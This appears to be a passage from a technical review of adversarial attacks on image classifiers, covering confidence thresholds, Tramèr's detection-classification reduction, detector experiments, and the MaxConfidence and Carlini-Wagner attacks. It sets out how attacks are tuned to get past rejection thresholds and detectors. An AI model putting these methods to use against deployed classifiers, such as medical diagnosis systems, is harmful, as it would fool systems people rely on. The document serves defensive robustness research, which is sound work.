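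Better calibration does not have to change robustness either. Dividing all logits by the same positive number changes every confidence but not the order of the classes, so an attacker can force exactly the same wrong answers as before. In a two-class classifier whose winning logit leads by 4 on accepted correct inputs and by 2 on accepted fooled ones, the confidences are 0.982 and 0.881, and the confidence ratio is 1.11. Halving the logits changes the confidences to 0.881 and 0.731 and raises the ratio to 1.20. If the evaluator then resets the threshold to the same false rejection rate, exactly the same inputs pass, so the classifier is no more robust despite the higher ratio.

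An attacker can also target the confidence value and leave the predicted class alone, which would spoil calibration without causing a single wrong answer.

### What a confidence of 0.9 means under attack

Bayes' rule shows how far an attacker can change the meaning of a calibrated confidence. Suppose that a share $q$ of all inputs are attacked and that the classifier gets every one of these wrong. Let $r$ be the share of attacked inputs with a confidence near 0.9, divided by the share of clean inputs with a confidence near 0.9. If the classifier is calibrated on clean inputs, the chance that an answer with confidence 0.9 is right is

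$$P(\text{right}\mid 0.9)=\frac{0.9\,(1-q)}{(1-q)+q\,r}$$

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacked. Of the 9,900 clean inputs, 2% (198) have a confidence near 0.9, and about 178 of these are classified correctly. If the attacked inputs have the same distribution of confidence as the clean ones, two of them are also near 0.9, and accuracy there drops only from 90% to 89.1%. But if the attacker steers half of the attacked inputs towards 0.9, so that $r = 25$, 50 of them are there and accuracy drops to 71.9%.

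| Share of inputs attacked | Right at 0.9, attacked inputs spread like clean ones | Right at 0.9, half of attacked inputs near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 89.1% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 81% | 23.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 3.5% |

If an attacker pushes the classifier's confidence on every altered image to 0.99, no altered images are left near 0.9. Answers at 0.9 are then still right nine times in ten, even if half of all inputs are attacked, but answers at 0.99 become unreliable.

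With the same numbers, a confidence value reveals little about whether an input has been manipulated. If 1% of inputs are attacked and half of those are steered towards 0.9, about one in five inputs near 0.9 has been tampered with. If the attacked inputs are instead spread like the clean ones, the share is one in a hundred. A defender could correct the confidences if $q$ and $r$ were known and stable, but the attacker chooses both and can change them at any time.

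### Why confidence often works without an attacker

Low confidence is still a useful warning sign for many ordinary mistakes. Where classes overlap in the training data, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, the network can learn to give both classes a moderate probability. Confidence is also fairly good at detecting unfamiliar images, which is harder to explain. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that it typically separates them from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed for the purpose usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. They propose two reasons why confidence can do this.

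One factor in detection is how the classes are arranged in the network's last layer. Each class has a direction, and its logit is large when an input's features point that way. Training spreads these directions out almost evenly, which leaves a lot of room between them where confidence is low. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and his co-authors fixed the directions in various ways and trained the rest of a small digit network around them. All the versions classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only the evenly spread arrangement and the one the network learned freely were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

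The other is that a deep network filters its input. Its last layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, such as the loop of a 9, and an unfamiliar image usually has few of these features or odd combinations of them. Weak features shrink all the logits. If the features of the cat photograph were half as strong, its logits would be 2, 1 and 0.5 and its confidence would fall from 0.84 to 0.63. Pearce and colleagues tried about 100 million random black-and-white patterns on a network trained on tiny images of digits. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but they all had recognisable traces of the digits.

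They reply to Hein and colleagues that inputs which grow without limit are easy to draw in two dimensions but rare in practice, since images, text and sound have bounded ranges. In their tests on networks with ordinary training, they attribute an average AUROC loss of 0.074 to unfamiliar images having the same last-layer features as familiar ones. They attribute a smaller loss, 0.042, to the combined effect of genuine ambiguity between classes and confidence that keeps rising outside the training data. They state that their results do not cover calibration or adversarial examples.

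Both sets of findings can be true because only one concerns images that someone searched for to get high confidence. Hein and colleagues measured both cases on the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The AUROC was 0.85 when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, but 0.034 for adversarial examples, so a random attacked image nearly always had higher confidence than a random clean one. Their attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, about three times the limit Stutz and colleagues used on the same dataset, so a weaker attacker might do less well. Still, with an AUROC so far below 0.5, a stricter confidence threshold would mostly remove clean images.

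### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

If confidence fails to detect adversarial examples, a better suspicion score might. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting them is as hard as classifying them correctly, if computing time is unlimited and the classifier only has to withstand changes half as large as the detector does. Many researchers have assumed that detection is easier.

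Tramèr's theorem starts from a detector, which here means a classifier that can also reject. It is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and also rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything. From any such detector one can build a classifier that always answers. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

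1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$, and the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$. An answer in step 1 must be right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

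$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the detector's answer for $x'$ is right as well. The new classifier can fail only on clean inputs where the detector was not robust in the first place. Its accuracy under attacks of size $\epsilon/2$ is therefore at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy at $\epsilon$.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, a receiver can correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

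The classifier is slow because step 2 must search every image in the neighbourhood of $\hat{x}$, which is not feasible for a neural network. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. This matters to Tramèr's argument because the evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power.

The reduction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, the midpoint between $x$ and the altered input is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. A robust classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the detector either gives the right answer for the altered input or finds a disagreement and rejects it. The detector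 also rejects clean inputs that lie too near a boundary, so accuracy on clean inputs can drop to the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

### What the reduction implies for claims about rejection

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

$$1-(\text{clean error}+\text{false rejection rate}+\text{share of attacked inputs it misses})$$

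Suppose a paper reports a clean error of 5%, a false rejection rate of 1% and 10% of attacked inputs getting through, for CIFAR-10 images and $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. If that held against every possible attack, the detector would be robust on at least 84% of images, and there would be a slow classifier with 84% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255. The best classifier known at the time of Tramèr's paper, without extra training data, reached about 79%. Either the result implies an unreported breakthrough in classification, or the paper's attacks were too weak.

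Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the matching classifier would also have needed 75%, but the best real classifier had 30%. Another detector, for handwritten digits, was reported to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

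Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which were designed without taking the detector into account. By then, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They concluded that researchers had been wrong to think certain properties were unique to adversarial examples.

The reduction still allows rejection to help. If a classifier withstands changes of 4/255 on 79% of images, the reduction allows a detector to withstand changes of 8/255 on the same share. Certified defences, whose robustness is proved rather than inferred from failed attacks, fit this pattern closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector that was also fast enough to use had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the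 detector at 16/255.

The theorem also does not rule out a detector that works well against a limited attacker, such as one who does not know that a threshold exists. It requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches (arbitrary patterns that cover one part of an image) does not. A detector far better than today's classifiers could also exist if very slow computation can achieve robustness that fast computation cannot.

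Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study this last possibility in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* by limiting the computing power of both sides. An attacker sends a batch of inputs, and a defender answers them and may flag some as suspicious. They prove that every classification task that is learnable with modest resources has a single broad attack, a defence, or both. The attack fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, and these defenders flag its inputs about as often as natural ones. The defence holds against every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's computing power. If the attack exists, no suspicion score that these weaker defenders could compute, from softmax or anything else, would reliably separate its inputs from natural ones.

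The guarantees are modest. At one setting, the attack causes errors on 21% of its inputs and changes the flag rate by at most 2 percentage points. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two exists for a practical task such as recognising photographs, and it doesn't limit the attacker to small changes.

For tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, Gluch and colleagues construct cases in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model. These cases rely on cryptographic assumptions and tasks built for the proof. They show that the extra computation can improve robustness in principle, but not that it would for an image classifier with a rejection threshold.

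## Experiments with attacks that ignore the threshold

The simplest way to test a rejection threshold is to attack the classifier as if the threshold did not exist. The evaluator makes adversarial examples with a standard attack, applies the threshold afterwards and counts how many still pass. Many early studies used this method, including most of those on the detectors that Tramèr later checked. The results apply to an attacker who does not know about the threshold, so they tend to make the defence look stronger than it is.

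### A vote among specialists

In 2017, Abbasi and Gagné tested their ensemble on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They had noticed that adversarial examples made from one class are mostly misclassified as one of a few other classes. For each of the ten classes, they trained one specialist network on the classes that account for at least 80% of these mistakes and a second on all the other classes. With a generalist trained on all ten classes, the ensemble had 21 networks.

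Exactly eleven networks know any given class: the generalist and one specialist from each of the ten pairs. If all eleven choose that class, the ensemble averages their outputs and ignores the rest. Otherwise it averages all 21, and then no class can have a confidence above 0.5. Ten networks never learned the class and give it zero. At least one of the other eleven prefers a different class, so it gives this one at most 0.5, and the remaining ten give it at most 1:

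$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 0.5}{21} = 0.5$$

A threshold of 0.5, the one they used, therefore rejects practically every image on which the eleven networks disagree.

Abbasi and Gagné made the altered images by attacking a separate network in three ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel once, by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. DeepFool takes small steps towards the nearest class boundary until it crosses it. The third attack is a slow search for the smallest change that fools the network. Each attack produced 9,943 altered digits and 8,152 altered photographs.

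At a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble accepted considerably fewer wrong answers than a plain network or a group of five ordinary networks. Its error on clean images, which includes correct answers it refused, rose slightly. Abbasi and Gagné published these rates as curves without exact figures, so the result is more useful for comparing designs than for judging how much protection each one gives. A change just large enough to fool one network often fails on another, so the ensemble classified most of the remaining images from the slow search correctly, and raising the threshold beyond 0.5 made little difference there.

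This was a lenient test, since the attacks took account of neither the threshold nor the ensemble.

### Confidence as a second check

*SafetyNet*, also from 2017, added a confidence rule to a separate detector. The detector records which units in the classifier's late layers are active and compares the pattern with those of known examples. The confidence rule rejects an image when the ratio of the second-highest confidence to the highest is above 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the top class therefore needs at least four times the confidence of the runner-up. That requires a confidence of 0.8 if only two classes are plausible, but only about 0.31 if the other nine classes share the remainder equally.

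The attacks in these tests tried to fool both the classifier and the detector, but they did not try to satisfy the confidence rule. The researchers ran the same tests with an older detector, a small extra network that reads the classifier's internal activations. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier had a mean confidence of 95.45% and the rule refused 7.22%. The results for three of the attacks were:

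| Detector | Attack | Mean confidence on attacked images | Refused by the confidence rule | Attack success without the rule | Attack success with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | $L_0$ | 73.95% | 43.58% | 19.73% | 9.86% |
| SafetyNet | $L_2$ | 69.36% | 53.96% | 18.70% | 7.32% |
| SafetyNet | DeepFool | 73.71% | 63.22% | 22.01% | 8.32% |
| Older detector | $L_0$ | 95.71% | 3.98% | 20.73% | 19.69% |
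| Older detector | $L_2$ | 96.68% | 5.50% | 12.30% | 11.57% |
| Older detector | DeepFool | 73.72% | 63.22% | 96.24% | 35.39% |

The rule at least halved attack success when the attacker also had to get past SafetyNet's detector. With the older detector, the $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks produced images with slightly higher confidence than clean ones, and the rule rejected a smaller share of them than of clean images. The classifier and the rule were the same in both cases, but the detector differed, and the confidence of the attack images changed with it.

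SafetyNet attributes the difference to a trade-off. Adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong class tend to have more abnormal activation patterns, so the detector catches them more easily, while the confidence rule catches those with low confidence. To get past both, an attacker would have to find an image that the classifier labels with enough confidence to pass the rule and whose activations are normal enough to pass the detector. Such images may be rare, but these attacks did not search for them, so the figures in the last column apply only to an attacker who knows half of the defence.

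Not all the mean confidences in the table can be used to calculate a confidence ratio, because the classifier still got many of the attacked images right, including about 70% of those in the $L_2$ test against SafetyNet. DeepFool is the exception, since the classifier got over 96% of its images wrong. Before the confidence rule, DeepFool's ratio was therefore roughly 95.45 / 73.71, or 1.29, on CIFAR-10 and 81.55 / 43.93, or 1.86, on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the rule rejected 95.51% of the DeepFool images and 10.98% of the clean ones, and cut attack success against SafetyNet from 45.26% to 2.32%.

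### The price of a stricter threshold

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a range of thresholds rather than one, which shows how much protection each extra refusal adds. Its suspicion score has two parts. The first uses small networks trained to reconstruct the activations of a classifier's earlier layers from those of its last layer. The reconstruction works well on clean images, but an attacked image often produces a large error in one or a few layers. The second part applies slight transformations to the image and measures how much the classifier's answer changes compared with its internal activations.

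The classifier was a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack was FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Yun and colleagues count false positives among all clean images, including those the classifier gets wrong. System accuracy is the share of clean images that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

| False positives | Attacked images detected | System accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
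|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.77% | 28.57% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% | 8.46% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.60% | 2.74% |
| 15% | 97.75% | 80.34% | 1.36% |
| 20% | 99.00% | 76.07% | 0.58% |
| 30% | 99.63% | 67.21% | 0.20% |

Attack success is lower than the share of attacked images that go undetected because the classifier still labels some of them correctly. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% stops 20 more attacks in every hundred and loses about 3 correct answers in every hundred clean images. Raising it from 10% to 15% stops only 1.4 more attacks and loses more than 4 correct answers.

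Whether a step is worth taking depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacked, moving from 1% to 5% false positives raises overall accuracy when

$$20.11\,p > 3.24\,(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 14%. The next step, to 10%, pays only if more than 41% of inputs are attacked, and the step to 15% only above 76%. Yun and colleagues likewise pick the 1% setting when they assume that at most one input in a hundred is an attack. This calculation treats refusing a good image as being just as bad as accepting a wrong answer. When wrong answers cost more, as in Chow's rule with a small refusal penalty, stricter settings become worthwhile sooner.

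The curve also depends on the attack. In a related set of tests, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 50% lowered FGSM's success from 9.20% to 0.04%, but lowered the success of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, only from 11.14% to 6.13%. The higher rate also lowered system accuracy on clean images from 88.70% to 48.70%. A 50% false positive rate puts the threshold at the median clean score, so about 6% of the AutoAttack images fooled the classifier and looked no more suspicious than the median clean image.

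An older detector's performance also depended on the attack. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) compared false positive rates on MNIST. Lowering the rate from 10% to 2% reduced detection by at most 4 percentage points for most attacks, but by considerably more for projected gradient descent with large budgets. Most of that larger drop came from a separate detection component, and little came from the confidence threshold.

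These false positive rates don't carry over to images of a different kind. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false positives on ordinary photographs, then applied it to altered but unattacked ones. It rejected 35.00% of images with random noise and 78.78% of pixelated images. Resetting the threshold on altered images brought both rates back to about 5%, but only because the evaluators knew what kind of alteration to expect.

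The larger gap appears when the attack takes the detector into account. With 5% false positives and a budget of 8/255, ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded on 0.73% of images. When Yun and colleagues changed its objective to also lower the suspicion score, it succeeded on 77% to 79% of the images that the classifier had originally got right.

### The confidence ratio at two thresholds

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) measured attack success and the confidence ratio together in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*. Their networks compute the distance from an image to each class and choose the nearest class. The distance to that class is the suspicion score, and a network rejects the image if this distance exceeds a limit $T$. Habib Zadeh et al. set $T$ so that a network classified either 98% or 95% of MNIST test images correctly. Without rejection, it classified about 99% correctly,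 so the false rejection rates were about 1% and 4%.

Each attack was run 900 times on each network, to turn each of the first 100 test images into each of the nine other digits. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative version of it (IGSA) and a third that follows the gradient instead of only its sign. The networks were trained with a new objective, a smoothed version of it or an older one from LeNet5, a digit reader from the 1990s. Training with and without noise added to the images gave six networks, and running all three attacks on each gave eighteen comparisons between the two limits.

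The stricter limit lowered attack success in all eighteen. The confidence ratio fell in eleven, stayed the same in three and rose in four. Habib Zadeh and colleagues describe a declining ratio as a consequence of stricter rejection, which fits most of their results but not all of them. These six comparisons show the range:

| Training objective | Noise | Attack | Wrong classes reached per image, 98% → 95% accuracy | Confidence ratio, 98% → 95% accuracy |
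|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | No | FGSM | 0.79 → 0.36 | 7 × 10¹¹⁶ → 8 × 10⁶⁵ |
| New | Yes | IGSA | 0.76 → 0.03 | 4,950 → 10²³ |
| Smoothed | No | IGSA | 4.86 → 1.41 | 11,091 → 103.6 |
| LeNet5 | Yes | FGSM | 1.63 → 0.80 | 2.37 → 2.30 |
| LeNet5 | No | FGSM | 1.80 → 1.25 | 2.12 → 2.12 |
| LeNet5 | No | IGSA | 2.15 → 1.40 | 1.61 → 1.66 |

The ratios are enormous because confidence in the first two kinds of network shrinks roughly as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the chosen class. These networks had roughly 98% accuracy with a distance limit of about 275, and an image at that distance has a confidence of about $10^{-119}$. Since the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the lowest accepted confidence, its maximum is about $10^{119}$. FGSM's ratio of $7\times10^{116}$ is close to this maximum on a logarithmic scale, so the fooled images must have been only just inside the limit. A stricter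 limit lowers the maximum, and the ratio falls with it.

Selection alone cannot explain a fall of this size. With FGSM and the new objective, the number of successes dropped from 79 to 36. If those 36 had been a subset of the same 79 images, their mean confidence could have risen by a factor of at most 79/36, or about 2.2, because removing images cannot increase the total. But the ratio fell by a factor of about $10^{51}$, so the attack must have produced different images at each limit. The attack software probably treated a refusal as a failure and kept enlarging the change until the network accepted the wrong class. If so, the attacks did respond to the threshold, but only in when they stopped.

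All four rises came from the iterative attack. In the largest, successes fell from 76 to 3, so the ratio of $10^{23}$ is based on three images. On such a scale, one fooled image with unusually high confidence can determine the average, and the ratio jumps when that image drops out.

The networks with the LeNet5 objective are a better guide to ordinary classifiers, because their outputs add up to 1, as softmax outputs do. Across their six comparisons, attack success fell by 26% to 54%, but the ratio never changed by more than 0.07. This may be because refusal is one of the outputs in this design, so an image right at the limit splits its confidence about evenly between the wrong class and refusal, wherever the limit is. If clean images have a confidence near 1, the ratio then stays around 2.

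Habib Zadeh and colleagues also count a high ratio as a sign of robustness, but their own figures give conflicting evidence. Tightening the limit on one network usually lowered the ratio even though fewer attacks succeeded. Between networks, the iterative attack reached 4.86 wrong classes per image on the noiseless network with the smoothed objective, which had a ratio of 11,091, but only 1.03 on an ordinary softmax network with a ratio of 1.62. The network with the higher ratio was therefore easier to fool by success rate, although the attack needed more than three times as large a change to each image.

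### Where the attack stopped

At the boundary between two classes, the classifier assigns both the same confidence, so neither can exceed 0.5. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves its images near this boundary. Their low confidence reflects the attack's stopping rule, and after a few more steps the classifier might have been as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one.

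Several of the results above fit this account. DeepFool is designed to stop at the decision boundary, and on its ImageNet images the second-ranked class had, on average, 77% of the top class's confidence. On the ordinary softmax network in Habib Zadeh and colleagues' tests, the ratios for the two single-step attacks were 2.00 and 1.97. With a clean confidence near 1, the fooled images had a mean confidence of about 0.5, the level at which two classes would tie. A threshold slightly above 0.5 can reject most of these images without making it any harder to find images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

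The extra effort needed to beat a rejection threshold may be small. Suppose the right class leads by 10 on the logit scale in a two-class classifier. An attack has to shift that lead by 10 to reach a tie. For a confidence of 0.95 in the wrong class, that class must lead by 2.9, so the total shift is 12.9. If the logits change at a steady rate as the input changes, the attacker needs a change only 29% larger to reach a threshold of 0.95 than to reach a tie.

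SafetyNet acknowledges that attacks such as DeepFool could continue past the decision boundary to increase the classifier's confidence, but argues that its detector would then catch the images more easily. This argument does not apply to a defence that uses confidence alone.

Attacks that continue after the label changes give better evidence. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked a program that looks for dividing cells in images of breast tissue. They could change one pixel in a 64-by-64-pixel image and see only the program's score, which runs from 0 for normal tissue to 1 for dividing cells. They started with images of dividing cells that scored at least 0.9. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the pixel change that lowered the score most, and the search continued after the score fell below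 0.5.

Of 3,749 attacks, 91% brought the score below 0.5 and 24% brought it below 0.05. With two classes, a score below 0.05 means a confidence above 0.95 in "normal". A confidence threshold of 0.95 would therefore have cut attack success from 91% to 24%. These percentages exclude 1,594 attacks in which the search stalled immediately. Counting those as failures lowers the success rates to about 64% without the threshold and 17% with it.

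In the published averages, mean confidence was 0.96 on the original images and between about 0.83 and 0.87 on the images that fooled the program, so the confidence ratio without a threshold was between about 1.10 and 1.17. A threshold of 0.95 would have limited the ratio to at most about 1.05. Attack success and the ratio would therefore both have fallen, on real data and with an attack that did not stop at the boundary. The threshold would also have rejected some correct answers, but fewer than half, because the median confidence on the original images was 0.96.

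In this experiment, the classifier's low confidence on many of the images that fooled it is evidence about the classifier itself, because the search was designed to raise that confidence and failed to. But the finding covers only single-pixel changes, one search method and images on which the classifier was already confident. An attacker who can change more pixels might do much better.

*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that rejecting low-confidence answers had no effect on ordinarily trained classifiers when the attack sought the highest possible confidence. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticised the common practice of testing new defences only with existing attacks, and introduced a gradient-based attack that also tries to avoid rejection.

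## Experiments with attacks that maximise confidence

An attacker who knows about a rejection threshold needs a wrong answer that comes with enough confidence to pass it. Instead of stopping when the predicted class changes, the attack can look for the altered input that gives some wrong class the highest probability. For an input $x$ with true class $y$ and a budget $\epsilon$, it searches for

$$\max_{k\ne y}\ \max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} p_k(x')$$

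where $p_k(x')$ is the softmax output for class $k$. The budget still limits the size of the change, but the attack will use all of it if that makes the classifier more confident.

### The MaxConfidence attack

Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot called this search MaxConfidence. It runs an attack towards each wrong class in turn and keeps the result with the highest confidence, so a classifier with ten classes requires nine attacks per image.

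They pointed out that ordinary untargeted attacks make classifiers with a rejection threshold look safer than they are. Such an attack lowers the probability of the right class, regardless of how the rest is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose one altered image gives the right class 0.02 and three wrong classes 0.40, 0.33 and 0.25, while another gives the right class 0.10 and one wrong class 0.88. The untargeted attack selects the first image because the right class has a lower probability there. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 rejects that image but would have accepted the other.

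According to the documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module*, part of a software library for attacking classifiers, MaxConfidence gives the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5 if its internal search is optimal. This is because a class with more than half of the probability is always the predicted class. If the most confident wrong answer within the budget is 0.93, that image passes every threshold up to 0.93, and no wrong answer within the budget could pass a higher one. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the threshold. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, adds that knowing it helps an attacker with many images and limited computing time, who can stop working on images that already pass.

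The guarantee fails when the threshold is below 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and the classifier gives one altered image a probability of 0.45 for a wrong class and 0.50 for the right class, so it still classifies the image correctly. It gives a second altered image 0.40 for the wrong class and 0.30 for each of two other classes, including the right one. The second image is a successful attack, but a search for the highest wrong-class probability would choose the first.

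The search can be guaranteed optimal for a linear classifier, but not for most neural networks. With two classes, the correct class leads by $w\cdot x + b$ in logits, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can reduce that lead by at most $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that reduces the lead achieves this in one step, if no pixel would leave its allowed range. With more classes, finding the highest probability for a given class is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global.

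Suppose the right class leads by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.953, and the weights $|w_i|$ add up to 60. A budget of 0.05 ties the two classes at 0.5. A budget of 0.10 puts the wrong class ahead by 3, with a confidence of 0.953, and a budget of 0.15 puts it ahead by 6, with a confidence of 0.998. The confidence ratio for this image drops from 1.91 to 1.00 and then to 0.95 as the budget grows, although the classifier has not changed.

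### The margin in Carlini and Wagner's attack

MaxConfidence fixes the size of the change and maximises confidence. The best-known attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner does the reverse: it sets a target for confidence and looks for the smallest change that reaches it. To make the classifier choose class $t$, it minimises

$$D(\delta) + \lambda\,\max\Big(\max_{j\ne t} z_j - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

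Here $D(\delta)$ is the size of the change, usually in the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and the $z$ are the logits of the altered image. The second term shrinks as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit. Once the target's logit is larger by $\kappa$, the term stops shrinking, and only a smaller change can reduce the total. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and the attack normally tries several values of it.

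Software libraries often call $\kappa$ "confidence", but it is a lead between logits, not a probability. With $K$ classes, a lead of $\kappa$ over every other class guarantees a softmax confidence of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

| Number of classes | Guaranteed confidence at $\kappa=5$ | Guaranteed confidence at $\kappa=10$ | $\kappa$ that guarantees 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 2.9 |
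| 10 | 0.943 | 0.9996 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.957 | 9.9 |

At $\kappa = 0$, the attack's objective doesn't improve beyond a tie, so its images tend to have a confidence of at most about 0.5. This setting is the default in CleverHans and in Foolbox, another common library, so an evaluator who doesn't change it tests the threshold with an attack that stops near the boundary.

According to CleverHans, a higher setting also gives a larger distortion. The setting controls confidence only roughly. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), confidence in the wrong class was low at a setting of zero and rose with higher settings, but not consistently. Average confidence was highest at a setting of about 1,000, but a setting of about 10 could bring confidence close to 100% when the attack was very strong in other respects.

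High-confidence adversarial examples also help an attacker who cannot see the classifier's parameters, because an image far beyond one network's decision boundary is more likely to fool another network than an image that has only just crossed it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used such examples against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image when aimed at the distilled network, and high-confidence examples made on an unprotected network also fooled it.

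Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, measured the effects of requiring a larger margin. Their networks detect whether someone has processed a photograph, for example with a median filter, which smooths an image. Standard software did not always reach the requested $\kappa$, so they changed the stopping rule so that the attack returns an image only if the wrong class leads by at least $\kappa$, and otherwise counts as a failure. They attacked one network and tested the resulting images on another with a different design. The paper gives distortion in decibels, which the last column converts to a typical change per pixel on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

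| Required lead on the first network | Images that fooled the second network | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 0.09 levels |
| 12 | 50.6% | 0.47 levels |
| 12.5 | 70.1% | 0.68 levels |
| 13 | 91.2% | 1.00 level |

Success on the second network rose more than tenfold, and so did the distortion, though even the largest distortion is very small. With two classes, leads of 12 and 13 correspond to confidences of at least 0.999994 and 0.999998. The first network's softmax output is therefore almost the same for images that fool the second network half of the time and images that fool it nine times in ten.

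The same lead can also mean different things on different networks. When Li and colleagues attacked another network, images with a lead of 50 on that network fooled a third network 56.0% of the time, and images with a lead of 100 fooled it 83.6% of the time. These figures count the third network's wrong classifications, and do not show how many of the images would have passed a threshold there.

### A defence that promised low confidence

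Error-correcting output codes were meant to make confident mistakes harder to produce. An ordinary classifier has one logit per class. This design instead gives each class a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and trains the network to reproduce it. The probability of a class depends on how closely the outputs match its codeword. An attacker has to change several outputs to turn one codeword into another, and the probability formula gives low confidence over a larger region between classes than softmax does. An earlier study had reported that Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 29% of CIFAR-10 images against this design, compared with 100% against an ordinary network, and that the design often gave low confidence on the images that did fool it.

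Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) tested both claims in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to the design and wrote a new one that pushes each output towards the matching entry in the wrong class's codeword. Both attacks have a margin like $\kappa$. The tests used 300 randomly chosen images, each with a random wrong class as the target. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the ratio is the true class's average probability before the attack divided by the target class's average probability afterwards. This is roughly the confidence ratio with no threshold.

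| Attack | Margin | Mean probability of the wrong class | Approximate confidence ratio | Attack success | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, adapted | 0 | 0.328 | 2.69 | 62.3% | 2.6 levels |
| Carlini and Wagner, adapted | 8 | 0.534 | 1.65 | 44.6% | 2.3 levels |
| Carlini and Wagner, adapted | 15 | 0.914 | 0.96 | 42.3% | 3.1 levels |
| New attack | 0 | 0.546 | 1.66 | 88.0% | 3.0 levels |
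| New attack | 5 | 0.993 | 0.91 | 82.7% | 4.3 levels |

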